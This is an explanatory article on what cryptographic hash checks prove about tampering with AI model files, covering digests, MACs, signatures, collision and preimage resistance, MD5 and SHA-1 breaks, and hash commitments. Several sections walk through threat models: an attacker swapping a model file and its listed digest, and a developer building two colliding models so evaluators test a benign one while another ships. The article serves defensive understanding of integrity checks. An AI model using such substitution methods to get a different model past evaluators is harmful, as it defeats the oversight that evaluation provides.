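# Hash-based integrity checks for AI models and record chains: what they prove about tampering

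## What a hash check compares

A hash check tests whether a file or set of records holds the same bytes now as it did at some earlier time. It uses a cryptographic hash function, a public algorithm that reduces data of any size to a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Someone computes the digest once and keeps it. Anyone who later has a copy of the data can compute the digest again, and if the two digests match, the copy is for all practical purposes identical to the data the first person hashed. Software publishers have long posted digests beside their downloads. Developers of AI models do the same with model files, and keepers of logs use digests to link each entry to the one before it.

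A matching digest can be strong evidence that a model file is identical to the file from which the reference digest was computed. People often offer it as proof that nobody has tampered with the model, which is a broader claim.

### One model, three parties

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and releases it publicly as 30 files totaling 140 GB. An outside evaluator downloads the files, tests the model for dangerous abilities and publishes the results. Some months later, a company reads those results, downloads the model from a hosting site and uses it to answer customers. The company wants to know whether it is running the model the evaluator tested.

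Nearly all of the 140 GB consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model gave useful output. At two bytes per weight, a common format, there are about 70 billion of them. A few small files hold the layout of the network, the vocabulary into which it splits text, and some settings. All of this is stored as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, in a fixed order. An attacker can change a few thousand weights without changing any file name or file size, and a person who opens the file won't be able to spot the change among so many numbers. Testing the model helps little, because an altered model may behave normally on almost every question. The company has to compare bytes, but it has no trusted second copy to compare them with.

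### How a file becomes a digest

*Hash Functions and Data Integrity* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) requires any hash function to compress an input of any finite length to a fixed number of bits and to be easy to compute. A cryptographic hash function must also make it infeasible to find different inputs that share a digest. SHA-256, the function most people meet in practice, outputs 256 bits, which tools display as 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, each standing for four bits). It processes the input in 64-byte blocks and carries a running result from each block to the next, so the final value depends on every bit of the input. The whole 140 GB takes about 2.2 billion blocks.

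Here are the SHA-256 digests of two very short texts, the single character 1 and the single character 2:

```
1   6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
2   d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
```

The two characters differ by two bits as stored. The digests differ in 129 of their 256 bits, about as many as two unrelated random strings would, and only three of the 64 hexadecimal characters match in the same position. Anyone can repeat this, but many text editors add an invisible line ending when they save a file, and that extra byte produces a third digest that resembles neither of these.

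Hashing uses no randomness and no secret, so the same input gives the same digest on every machine, and anyone can compute it. *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter from Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, begins with these two properties. The fact that anyone can compute a digest creates a problem discussed later.

A digest cannot be strictly unique, because there are far more possible files than digests. Menezes and colleagues calculate that if a function with n-bit output spreads its inputs evenly, about 2^(t−n) inputs of t bits share each digest. The 140 GB model is about 1.12 trillion bits long, so the number of other strings of the same length with the same digest is 2 raised to the power of roughly 1.12 trillion. Nobody knows how to find one of these strings. Two inputs picked at random have the same digest with probability 2^−256, or about one in 10^77. People who call a digest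 a fingerprint mean that it is unique in this practical sense.

### Recording, recomputing, comparing

Write A for the artifact, meaning the stored thing that someone wants to check, and H for the hash function. On release day the laboratory computes

d = H(A)

and records it. This d is the reference digest. Months later the company holds a copy A′ that may or may not be the same, and computes

d′ = H(A′).

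The program that does this second calculation is the verifier. It reports the copy as valid if d′ = d and invalid otherwise. With 30 files, it makes 30 comparisons. The company can therefore check 140 GB of model against 960 bytes of reference digests, without needing the laboratory's copy.

Menezes and colleagues describe the same routine, with the digest recorded at time T1 and the file tested at time T2. They also require somebody to protect the digest between T1 and T2, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit. The file itself doesn't need protection, so hashing means guarding a tiny digest instead of a huge file.

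A mismatch proves that the inputs differ, because identical inputs always give identical digests. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook, notes that the hash does not show what was modified. If file 17 fails, the cause could be an attack, an interrupted download, a failing disk, a newer version that the laboratory uploaded without updating its list, or a typing error in the list. A match leaves open the possibility that A′ is a different input with the same digest, but for a sound hash function that possibility is negligible.

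A match also doesn't show that the file stayed unchanged between the two moments. If someone swapped the file in March and restored the original in April, a check in May would pass, even though any computer that loaded the file in between would have run the altered model.

### Checksums, keyed codes and signatures

Several other short values travel alongside files, and people confuse them with digests.

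A checksum, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) that network hardware computes, detects accidental errors such as a flipped bit or a garbled packet. It does not protect against deliberate tampering because an attacker can easily adapt the checksum to fit the altered message, as Wander points out in lecture slides from the University of Duisburg-Essen. A cryptographic hash makes it infeasible to alter a file so that it still matches a digest already on record.

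A message authentication code, or MAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone who has the key can produce the right value for a given file. The most common kind, HMAC, uses an ordinary hash function to hash the key together with the message, then hashes the key again together with that result. The second pass is necessary because, with SHA-256, a single hash of the key followed by the message would let an attacker who has seen one valid code, and who knows the combined length of key and message, compute a valid code for a longer message without learning the key. In 2009, two researchers showed that the photo site Flickr had this flaw (Krzyzanowski, 2026, *Authenticating Messages with Shared Secrets*).

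HMAC suits two parties who already share a secret, but it works badly for a public release. If the laboratory gave the same key to everyone who downloads the model, any of them could make valid codes for a forged version. Even when only two parties hold the key, an outsider shown a file and its code cannot tell which party produced the code.

A digital signature replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. The laboratory signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. In practice the laboratory signs a digest rather than the full 140 GB, so signatures also depend on hashing.

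### Six claims that a match seems to support

When the company's verifier returns "valid" 30 times, the engineer may draw any of six conclusions. Each can be false while others are true.

| Claim | How it can fail although every digest matches | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The bytes are the same | The reference digest came from an altered copy, so the bytes are the same as the wrong thing | A reference digest from a trustworthy source |
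| A named party vouched for them | A stranger computed the digests and put the laboratory's name above them | A signature under a key known to belong to the laboratory |
| They existed by a certain date | Someone computed the digest in December and wrote "June" beside it | A copy of the digest that an outsider already held in June |
| Nothing is missing | Twenty-nine files match, and the thirtieth is absent along with its line in the list | A trustworthy list of everything that should be there |
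| This is the original | Someone modified the laboratory's model and released the result with correct digests of its own | An account of who made the files, from what and how |
| It is safe to use | The laboratory's own release was faulty or malicious from the start | Tests of the model, and care in loading it |

By itself, the comparison tests only the claim in the top row. A match shows that A′ is identical to whatever data produced d. If the company copied its reference digests from a third party's re-upload, a match shows that its files are identical to the re-uploaded ones, but not that they are identical to the laboratory's originals.

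Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, describes these limits for model files. Modelstamp is a Python library that records a model's SHA-256 digest and the versions of the software around it, then checks both before loading the model. Dhekne assumes that the model was trustworthy when the user recorded it, and concedes that a model already malicious by then will pass every later check. Dhekne tested eight attacks and alterations under controlled conditions, including some that the design was never meant to stop. Two of those succeeded, as predicted. In one, a second holder of the shared HMAC key forged the evidence. In the other, a replay, an old but authentic model and its record replaced the current ones. Replay matters to anyone who deploys models because every byte matches what the developer once published. If the developer has since withdrawn version 1 over a defect, a company that receives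 version 1 with version 1's digests will still see the check pass.

Dhekne is also concerned about the software that runs the model. Upgrading a library may change the model's behaviour even if every byte of the model file stays the same. The digest covers only the model, not the software the evaluator tested it on.

The company's own calculation cannot support the claim about dates, because a digest contains no date, but other evidence can support it quite well. If the laboratory had printed d in a newspaper in June, someone must have had the bytes by June, since nobody can work out the digest of a file that does not exist yet. June would still be only the latest possible date for the files, which could be years older.

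### Does a hash provide integrity at all?

In February 2017 the cryptographer David Wong commented on a widely read Stack Exchange answer to *What are the differences between a digital signature, a MAC and a hash?* The answer includes a table in which hashes, MACs and signatures all provide "integrity". Wong objected that a MAC does but a hash does not. Two months later, in *A hash function does not provide integrity!*, Wong (2017) called the table false, arguing that a cryptographic hash function has only three properties, collision resistance, preimage resistance and second-preimage resistance, each of which concerns how hard it is to find certain inputs.

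Wong did not spell out an attack, but one could work as follows. Suppose the laboratory posts its 30 files and a list of their digests on the same page of the hosting site, and an attacker gains control of that page. The attacker replaces file 17 with a doctored version, computes the new file's digest, and overwrites line 17 of the list. When the company downloads everything and runs its verifier, it gets 30 valid results. The attack requires no flaw in SHA-256, because the attacker only has to hash the doctored file, not find two files with the same digest. Krzyzanowski introduces MACs by pointing out that whoever changes a message can compute a new digest for it, so a hash on its own does not even establish that the message is unaltered.

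The reply is that nobody should rely on a hash alone. The MIT course notes *Collision Resistance and File Authentication* (2023) describe a case close to the company's. A publisher distributes a large update through untrusted mirror sites but serves the digest from its own server. The user downloads the file from the nearest mirror and compares its hash with the publisher's digest. A malicious mirror can send a different file, but it cannot change the digest, so the comparison reveals the substitution. In CS 161's example, the developers of the Ubuntu operating system print their digest in the newspaper and on business cards. Smart's textbook *Cryptography* suggests keeping the digest on a floppy disk in a safe. All of these provide what lecture slides from IIT call an authentic channel, which anyone can read and no one can modify. The channel does not need to be secret, and because a digest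 is so short, it does not need to be fast.

Part of the disagreement is about what "integrity" means. The Stack Exchange answer reproduced in m-mokhtari's *Digital Signature vs MAC vs Hash* defines it as confidence that nobody has *accidentally* modified the message. By that definition, a digest attached to the file provides integrity, and the table is correct. The answer's original author said much the same to Wong in the comments, pointing to the definitions above the table. By the stronger definition that most people have in mind when they talk about tampering, Wong is right about the function, and the textbooks are right about the procedure, which combines the function with a protected digest.

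A list of digests on the same page as the files helps the company detect broken downloads, but it is a poor test for attacks on that page. If the company gets the list by a route that the attacker cannot reach, the trick with line 17 no longer works. To pass the comparison, the attacker would then have to produce a different file with a digest already on the list. How hard that is depends on whether the attacker had any part in making the original.

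## Which resistance property a tampering claim needs

Suppose the company holds a trusted reference digest d = H(A), and its verifier accepts a downloaded file A′ as valid. If A′ differs from A, the two files are a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same digest. So if nobody can find collisions in H, nobody can get the verifier to accept a wrong file.

The argument assumes that d is the digest of A, but an attacker who can replace d doesn't need a collision. The argument also doesn't establish how hard a collision is to find. Matching a file that the laboratory made alone takes a much larger search than designing two files with the same digest.

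### Three games

Cryptographers define each resistance property as a game in which an attacker receives some input and wins by producing an output that passes a test. The property holds if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

| Property | The attacker receives | The attacker wins with | Cost for an n-bit digest | Cost for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
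| Collision resistance | Only the function H | Any two different inputs with the same digest | About 2^(n/2) | 2^128 |
| Second-preimage resistance | An input A | A different input with the same digest as A | About 2^n | 2^256 |
| Preimage resistance | A digest d | Any input whose digest is d | About 2^n | 2^256 |

These work estimates are for generic attacks, in which the attacker keeps trying inputs against a function whose outputs look random. A flaw in a particular function can make an attack take much less work. Older texts call collision resistance "strong" and second-preimage resistance "weak" collision resistance. In *Cryptographic Hash Functions*, a set of lecture slides from Eindhoven University of Technology, Hülsing tells students to avoid those names.

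### Why collisions cost only the square root

An attacker who must match one given digest succeeds with probability 2^−n on each try, so they need about 2^n tries. If any collision will do, the attacker can compare all the digests with each other. After q hashes there are q(q−1)/2 pairs, each matching with probability 2^−n, so the number of chances to find a collision grows roughly as q².

To get the exact figure, write N = 2^n for the number of possible digests. The second digest misses the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third misses both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The probability that q digests are all different is

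(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) ··· (1 − (q−1)/N) ≈ e^(−q²/2N).

Setting this equal to one half gives q ≈ 1.18 √N, or about 1.18 × 2^(n/2), which is called the birthday bound. With N = 365 the formula gives 22.5, which is why a room of 23 people has a better than even chance of containing two people who share a birthday.

The attacker doesn't need to store 2^128 digests, which would be impossible. Hülsing describes a method that hashes a starting value, then repeatedly hashes the result. Because the number of digests is finite, the sequence must eventually enter a loop, typically after about 2^(n/2) steps. The value just before the loop begins and the last value inside the loop are different inputs with the same digest. Two copies of the calculation, one running twice as fast as the other, can detect the loop with almost no memory.

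The MIT course notes compare these exponents with the output of the Bitcoin network, which computed about 2^68 hashes a second in late 2022, or 2^92 a year. At that rate, 2^128 hashes would take 2^36 years, roughly 69 billion. An attacker hashing at the same rate for one year would have about a 2^−73 chance of finding a SHA-256 collision, which is less likely than winning the Mega Millions jackpot twice in a row.

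With a 128-bit digest, a network of that speed would do the 2^64 hashes needed for a collision in a sixteenth of a second, but would take 69 billion years to match one given file. Whether the digest protects the company therefore depends on whether its attacker needs only a collision or has to match a given file.

### An outsider alters an honest release

In the simplest case, the attacker appears only after the laboratory has trained its model, written the 30 files and recorded their digests. The attacker may control a mirror site or the company's own storage, but had no influence over the original file 17 or its recorded digest. To get a doctored file 17 past the verifier, the attacker has to find a second preimage, which takes 2^256 hashes with a generic attack.

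Having the original file rather than just its digest helps an attacker slightly if the file is long. The attacker can try to match any of the intermediate results that SHA-256 passes from block to block, then copy the rest of the original from that point on. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, gives the resulting loss of second-preimage strength as log₂(len(M)/B) bits, where len(M) is the message length and B is the block length, both in bits. An average file in the release is about 4.7 GB, or 73 million blocks, so the loss is about 26 bits. An attack would still take about 2^230 hashes, far more than the 2^140 that, by the MIT notes' estimate, would use up a year of the sun's energy.

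An attacker who doesn't care which file to replace also needs fewer tries. Suppose a hosting site publishes 2^20 digests, about a million. The attacker makes variants of a malicious file and looks up each variant's digest in the full list. Each try matches some entry with probability 2^20/2^256 = 2^−236, so the expected number of tries falls from 2^256 to 2^236. In general, T targets divide the expected number of tries by T. The 30 files of one release reduce it only to about 2^251.

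An attacker who uses this shortcut cannot choose the victim. The malicious file will pass as whichever of the million files it matches, and the attacker must then deliver it to someone who wants that one. Against SHA-256 the shortcut makes no practical difference. It matters more for short digests, and people unintentionally shorten digests by comparing only part of them. In 2007 three cryptographers admitted that at least two of them usually compared only the first three and last three bytes. An attacker could pass this 48-bit check after about 2^48 tries, which would take three days at 2^30 hashes a second. With a million acceptable targets, it would take about 2^28 tries, or a quarter of a second.

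### A developer prepares two models

Now suppose the evaluator cannot assume the laboratory is honest. The laboratory has a well-behaved model and a second one that it does not want tested. Before anyone records a digest, it adjusts both models until they have the same one. It sends the well-behaved model to the evaluator, who tests it and publishes the results together with d. The laboratory then ships the other model to the company, which trusts the evaluator. The company computes d′ and finds that it matches d, even though the evaluator was honest and neither of them made a mistake.

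The laboratory only had to find a collision, because it chose both files. Hülsing describes a method that Yuval published in 1979 for finding a collision between two meaningful documents. For an n-bit hash, the attacker finds n/2 places in each document where a small change makes no difference to the reader, such as a tab in place of a space, and hashes the variants. Each document has 2^(n/2) variants, so there are 2^n ways to pair a variant of one with a variant of the other, and on average one pair will have matching hashes.

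A model has many such places. Changing the last bit of a two-byte weight usually alters its value by less than one percent, so for SHA-256 the laboratory could use the last bits of 128 weights out of 70 billion. If these weights are at the end of a file, they fill only 256 bytes, so the laboratory can hash everything before them once and repeat only the last few blocks for each variant. The search would still take about 2^129 hashes, which is infeasible. For a 128-bit digest, it would take about 2^65.

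Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Vulnerability of software integrity and code signing applications to chosen-prefix collisions*, carried out this kind of swap with programs. They used MD5, a 128-bit hash function with flaws that let collisions be found with much less computation than the birthday bound. One program printed "Hello World" and stopped, while the other printed "Goodbye World" in an endless loop. They appended 832 computed bytes to each file, which gave both files the same MD5 digest without changing what either program did. The calculation took less than two days on a PlayStation 3. When they signed one file, the signature was also valid for the other because a signature covers only the digest.

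Stevens and colleagues' method cannot produce a file that matches an existing digest. The attacker must prepare both files before anyone publishes or signs the digest, and Stevens and colleagues state that existing files without such preparation are not vulnerable. The hash function therefore gave no protection against someone who supplied both files, but an honest release already on record remained safe from this attack.

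They also point out, against their own result, that the attack requires the ability to manipulate a file before its digest is recorded, and that someone with that much access could probably do worse things more easily. This objection is fair for a software company worried about its own employees. It is much weaker when an outside evaluator is checking a developer, because the developer always has that access, and one reason to record a digest is to prevent the developer from substituting another model.

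The attacker can be someone other than the developer. Stevens and colleagues point out that the harmless file can come from anyone, as long as the attacker can get the computed bytes into it before the vendor signs. A contributor who supplies one of the smaller files in a model release, or a final round of training, might be able to do this. An alert engineer could notice 832 random-looking bytes at the end of a program, but in a file of 16-bit weights they would replace only 416 numbers among billions, and the attacker could put them anywhere.

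If anyone the company wants protection from could have influenced the file before its digest was recorded, the digest has to come from a collision-resistant function.

### Publishing the digest of a secret

A digest can also prove that someone had a document before they revealed it. The author publishes d = H(m) now and reveals m later, and anyone can then check that m matches d. Cryptographers call d a commitment. It should be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out m from d, and binding, meaning that the author cannot later reveal a different document that matches d. A laboratory might commit in this way to a set of test questions or an unreleased model.

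In April 2026, Anthropic published hash commitments to reports of security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described flaws that one of the company's language models had found in widely used software. Over 99 percent of these flaws were still unfixed, so the researchers could not publish the details and instead published the 224-bit SHA-3 digests of some of the unreleased reports. They promised to release each report no later than 135 days after telling the people responsible for the software about the flaw. They note that a commitment proves nothing about what a file contains, and that the file could be empty.

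Anthropic explains that its commitment scheme relies on preimage resistance, since it is hard to recover a document from its digest. It adds that "for similar reasons" it cannot later reveal a different document with the same digest. Preimage resistance supports hiding, but binding requires collision resistance. Without it, a dishonest Anthropic could have written two reports with the same digest before publishing that digest, as in the two-model swap. For a 224-bit digest, a generic attack takes 2^112 hashes to find such a pair and 2^224 to recover a hidden report. The commitments were safe against both attacks in practice, because even 2^112 hashes would have taken the 2022 Bitcoin network about a million years.

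A hash function can have one of these properties without the other. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) published an MD5 digest in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* and announced that it committed them to the name of the winner. On the same page they admitted to having prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with that digest. Giving twelve files the same digest took eleven collisions, arranged like a knockout tournament, and the computed bytes sat inside an invisible image in each PDF. Each file contained only one name, so a reader who saw one of them after the election would have found no trace of the other eleven. The digest didn't reveal any of the names, but it left the three researchers free to pick whichever one turned out to be right.

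An author can also defeat binding without a collision by publishing commitments to twelve predictions and later mentioning only the correct one. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of its commitments. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a digest, even if it withdraws the finding, so readers can count the commitments Anthropic never opened. The ledger uses 512-bit digests, which raises the work of a generic collision search to 2^256 operations.

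### Secrets that someone could guess

Preimage resistance protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. Suppose the laboratory commits to the number of safety tests its model failed by publishing a SHA-256 digest that begins 6b86b273. A reader who hashes the character 0 and then the character 1 will find a match on the second try, without reversing the function. The formal definition assumes that the challenger picks the hidden input at random from a large set, so it doesn't cover a number between 0 and 20.

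The remedy is random padding. The laboratory picks a string r of 256 random bits, publishes H(r ‖ m), where ‖ joins the two strings, and keeps r secret until it reveals m. A reader who guesses m correctly cannot confirm the guess without r. The laboratory must fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise, it could later move the boundary between r and m and reveal a different m without finding a collision. The MIT notes give the example of "key" followed by "value", which produces the same string as "ke" followed by "yvalue".

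Even with padding, hiding requires a little more than preimage resistance. A function could copy half of its input into the digest and scramble the rest. Nobody could recover a complete input, but half of the secret would be public. People who use SHA-256 or SHA-3 for commitments make the stronger, though widely accepted, assumption that the digest reveals nothing useful about the input.

Anthropic's list of the fields in each ledger entry includes no random value. It does include the project, the type of flaw, several timestamps, a written description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the SHA-256 digest of a demonstration file. An outsider who suspected a particular flaw would have to match all of this exactly, down to the wording, so the entries are probably hard to guess. But this protection depends on the amount of detail in each report. Fields unknown at the time are set to null,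 and an entry with little else in it would be easier to guess.

### How the properties relate

*Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) showed that whether collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance or preimage resistance depends on details that the usual definitions leave out. Textbooks often state that it implies the first, and sometimes that it implies the second too. For example, a definition may say that it is hard to find a second input matching "any specified input" without making clear whether this must hold for a randomly chosen input or for the worst possible choice.

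The definitions use a family of hash functions instead of a single one. A key selects one member of the family, and the key is public, unlike the secret key of a MAC. The key and the challenge (the input or digest that the attacker has to match) can each be random or fixed at the worst case. Fixing both would make the game trivial to win, because some attacker would have the answer built in, so seven definitions remain.

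| Name | The attacker must find | Member of the family | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre | A preimage | Random | Digest of a random input |
| ePre | A preimage | Random | Any digest, fixed beforehand |
| aPre | A preimage | Any member, fixed beforehand | Digest of a random input |
| Sec | A second preimage | Random | Random input |
| eSec | A second preimage | Random | Any input, fixed beforehand |
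| aSec | A second preimage | Any member, fixed beforehand | Random input |
| Coll | A collision | Random | None |

The letter e stands for "everywhere" and a for "always". Both versions are stronger than the plain one, so eSec and aSec each imply Sec, and ePre and aPre each imply Pre.

Coll implies Sec and eSec, because an algorithm that finds second preimages can also be used to find collisions. We pick an input M, and the algorithm returns a different input M′ with the same digest, so M and M′ are a collision. Coll does not imply aSec. Suppose we take a collision-resistant family and change one member so that it gives every input the digest 000…0. A random key almost never selects that member, so the family still satisfies Coll, but anyone can find second preimages for that member.

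Of the seven properties, eSec applies directly to the two-model problem. Rogaway and Shrimpton show that it is equivalent to a game in which the attacker first chooses an input, then learns the random key, and only then looks for a second input with the same hash. An evaluator could follow this order by accepting the model first, then drawing a random key and publishing it with the digest. The developer could no longer prepare two matching models in advance, because the key that determines the hash function would not yet have been drawn.

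Proving that collision resistance implies preimage resistance is harder, because a machine that finds preimages may not give us a collision. In the obvious proof, we pick a random M, compute its digest and give the digest to the machine, which returns some M′ with that digest. But M′ may be M itself, and then there is no collision. Hülsing gives students this proof and asks them to find the mistake.

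The function that returns its input unchanged is collision resistant but not preimage resistant, because no two inputs share an output and anyone can read the input off the output. The proof that collision resistance implies preimage resistance does work if the function compresses a lot, because most inputs then share their digest with many others. The machine receives only the digest, which doesn't identify which of these inputs was M, so it returns a different one at least half of the time. The exception is an M with a unique digest. There are 2^n digests, so at most 2^n of the 2^m inputs of length m have a unique one, and a random M is among them with probability at most 2^(n−m).

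Rogaway and Shrimpton therefore call this a provisional implication, with an error of 2^(n−m). The error is negligible for a model file of several gigabytes, but for a 256-bit secret under a 256-bit hash it is 2^0 = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

Preimage resistance, for its part, does not imply either of the others. Their counterexample takes a good function H and builds a new one, H3, which replaces the last bit of the input with a 0 and then applies H:

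H3(M) = H(M with its last bit set to 0).

H3 is still hard to invert. Suppose a machine could invert it, and we gave it the digest under H of a random M. Half of the time M ends in 0, so its digest under H3 is the same, and the input the machine returns, with its last bit set to 0, is a preimage under H. Anyone who can invert H3 can therefore invert H with at least half the success rate. But finding a second preimage for H3 is trivial, since flipping the last bit of any file leaves the digest unchanged. If the laboratory used H3, anyone could alter its model this way and pass the check, even though nobody could reconstruct the model from the digest. The fact that a hash is "one-way", which popular explanations tend to emphasize, is therefore no evidence that it can detect tampering.

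### Collisions always exist

SHA-256 is a fixed function with no key, which creates a logical problem for the definition of collision resistance. There are more inputs than digests, so collisions must exist, even among strings of at most 256 bits. A short program that prints one such pair and runs instantly therefore exists, even though nobody knows which pair to write in it. This makes it false to say that no efficient program finds collisions in SHA-256. *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains, for the related function SHA-512, that people actually mean "no human being knows the algorithm", which is difficult to express mathematically.

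Keyed families avoid the problem, because no short program can contain a collision for every key. But they do not describe how real hash functions were made. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) considers treating the starting value inside SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256, as a key that NIST happened to draw. NIST never said it drew anything at random, and the constant 67452301 EFCDAB89 98BADCFE 10325476 C3D2E1F0 does not look like a random draw. With the bytes of each group reversed, the first two groups count up from 0 to F and the next two count back down.

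Rogaway changes what the theorems claim. A traditional security theorem has the form "if an effective attack on this system exists, then an effective method of finding collisions exists". For a fixed hash function, such a method always exists, so the theorem is trivially true. Rogaway instead gives an explicit procedure for turning any known attack on the system into a collision. So if nobody knows how to find collisions, nobody knows how to attack the system.

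The main example is the practice of signing a file's digest. Suppose an attacker can produce a valid signature on a file that the laboratory never signed. Compute the digest of the forged file and compare it with the digests of all the files that the laboratory did sign. If it equals one of them, the two files are a collision. If it equals none of them, the attacker has forged a signature on a new digest, which breaks the signature scheme itself. In Rogaway's notation,

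Adv(breaking the signature scheme) + Adv(finding a collision) ≥ Adv(forging a signed file),

where Adv is the probability of success. The proof spells out both attacks, and they take barely more time than the forgery.

The argument about the company's verifier already has this form. Anyone who holds the original A and a falsely accepted A′ can publish the two files as a collision, and everyone else can check it in minutes. This makes the claim precise without defining what humanity knows, but the claim still depends on people failing to find collisions. Rogaway acknowledges that the approach gives no guidance on how to recognize or build a function for which they will fail. The evidence for any particular function is how hard people have tried to find collisions and how far they have got.

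## Choosing a hash function and digest length

Cryptographers judge a hash function by the attacks they have found on it. Most attacks exploit the way the function splits a file into blocks and scrambles each block in many small steps, so knowing the steps of SHA-256 makes them easier to follow.

### Inside one block of SHA-256

SHA-256 first pads the file to a multiple of 64 bytes by appending a single 1 bit, some zeros, and the file's length as a 64-bit number. It then keeps a state of eight 32-bit numbers, called words, whose starting values come from the square roots of the first eight primes. Each 64-byte block changes the state, and the state after the last block is the digest.

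Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *New Collision Attacks on Round-Reduced SHA-512*, give the equations for SHA-512, which has the same layout with larger words and more steps. Each block supplies 16 words, W0 to W15. SHA-256 expands them to 64 by computing every later word from four earlier ones:

W(i) = σ1(W(i−2)) + W(i−7) + σ0(W(i−15)) + W(i−16)

Here σ0 and σ1 shift and rotate the bits of a word and combine the results, and the addition drops any carry beyond 32 bits. The function then runs 64 steps, one for each word. Each step mixes the next word and a constant into the state and produces two new words, which replace the two oldest. After the last step, the function adds the state from before the block to the result, because without that addition anyone could run the steps backwards.

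An attacker can choose the first 16 words freely, but the formula determines the other 48. If two different blocks produce the same state, the attacker can append any amount of identical data to both files and their digests will still match.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, also has 64 steps, but it uses the same 16 words four times in different orders. SHA-1, from 1995, has 80 steps and expands the words, but only by rotating them and combining them with XOR, an operation that compares two words bit by bit. This makes it easy to predict how a change in one word spreads to the others.

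In August 2004, Wang, Feng, Lai and Yu announced the first MD5 collisions. They used differential cryptanalysis, choosing two inputs with a small, carefully placed difference so that the resulting differences inside the function cancel. An ordinary computer can now find an MD5 collision in seconds. In 2005, Wang, Yin and Yu described an attack on SHA-1 that would take about 2^69 hashes, compared with the birthday bound of 2^80. The first actual SHA-1 collision came in February 2017, when *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, presented two different PDF files with the same digest. The computation was equivalent to about 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 110 years on a single graphics card.

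The two PDF files had to begin with the same bytes. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with any two beginnings and computes bytes to append to each so that the digests match. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger used this method to give their "Hello World" and "Goodbye World" programs the same MD5 digest. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, produced a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 using 900 rented graphics cards for two months. They paid $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

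| Function | Kind of collision | Work in hashes | Reported cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Same beginning | 2^16 (2009) | Well under a second |
| MD5 | Chosen prefix | 2^39 (2009) | About nine minutes at 2^30 hashes a second |
| SHA-1 | Same beginning | 2^61.2 (2020) | $11,000 |
| SHA-1 | Chosen prefix | 2^63.4 (2020) | $45,000 |

In 2008, seven researchers, including Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, used a chosen-prefix collision in MD5 to forge a web certificate. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate, a small file that holds its name and public key. One authority, RapidSSL, still signed MD5 digests. The researchers prepared two certificates with the same digest. One was an ordinary certificate for a site they owned, and the other made its holder a certificate authority. RapidSSL signed the first, and the researchers copied the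 signature onto the second. They could have used the forgery to impersonate any secure website, so they gave it an expiry date in the past.

The researchers had to prepare the collision before RapidSSL filled in the certificate's serial number and start time. They could predict both because RapidSSL numbered its certificates in order and set the start time exactly six seconds after the customer's request. Certificate authorities must now put at least 64 random bits in every serial number. The evaluator's random key in Rogaway and Shrimpton's eSec game works for the same reason, since the attacker has to commit to a file before learning a value that affects the digest. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, was a real attack that used an MD5 collision to sign fake Windows updates with a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

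### Old releases with MD5 digests

None of these attacks lets an outsider match an MD5 digest that is already on record. In 2009, Sasaki and Aoki found a way to compute MD5 preimages with 2^123.4 hashes instead of 2^128. At the Bitcoin network's 2022 speed, 2^123.4 hashes would take almost three billion years. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier attacks, but nobody has produced a second preimage for MD5.

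Suppose the company wants to use a dataset that a university released in 2003 with a list of MD5 digests. A match is still strong evidence that the dataset is unaltered, provided the list is authentic and nobody with access to the files before release was dishonest. The early date strengthens this evidence because no method for finding MD5 collisions was public before 2004. For a release from 2015, the company would have to ask who could have influenced the files.

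Once the old MD5 check passes, the company should compute SHA-256 digests and use those from then on. The new digests protect the company's copy, but they cannot be used to tell whether the publisher prepared a second dataset with the same MD5 digests and gave it to someone else.

### How far attacks on SHA-256 have got

Nobody has published an attack that finds collisions in all 64 steps of SHA-256 faster than the birthday bound. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer steps to see how much margin remains. The record stood at 31 steps from 2013 until early 2026, when *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on 37. In May, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported the first practical collision attack on 35 steps. In June, *Pushing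 Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on 38 steps.

| Steps, out of 64 | Attack | Work | Generic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Collision | Practical | 2^128 |
| 36 | Collision | 2^58.1 | 2^128 |
| 38 | Collision | 2^104.3 | 2^128 |
| 39 | Collision | No effective attack | 2^128 |
| 45 | Preimage | 2^255.5 | 2^256 |
| 47 | Preimage | Slightly below 2^256 | 2^256 |

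The 36-step attack needs about a thirtieth as many hashes as the 2017 SHA-1 collision, so a well-funded team could carry it out. Extending it to 38 steps takes 80 trillion times as much work.

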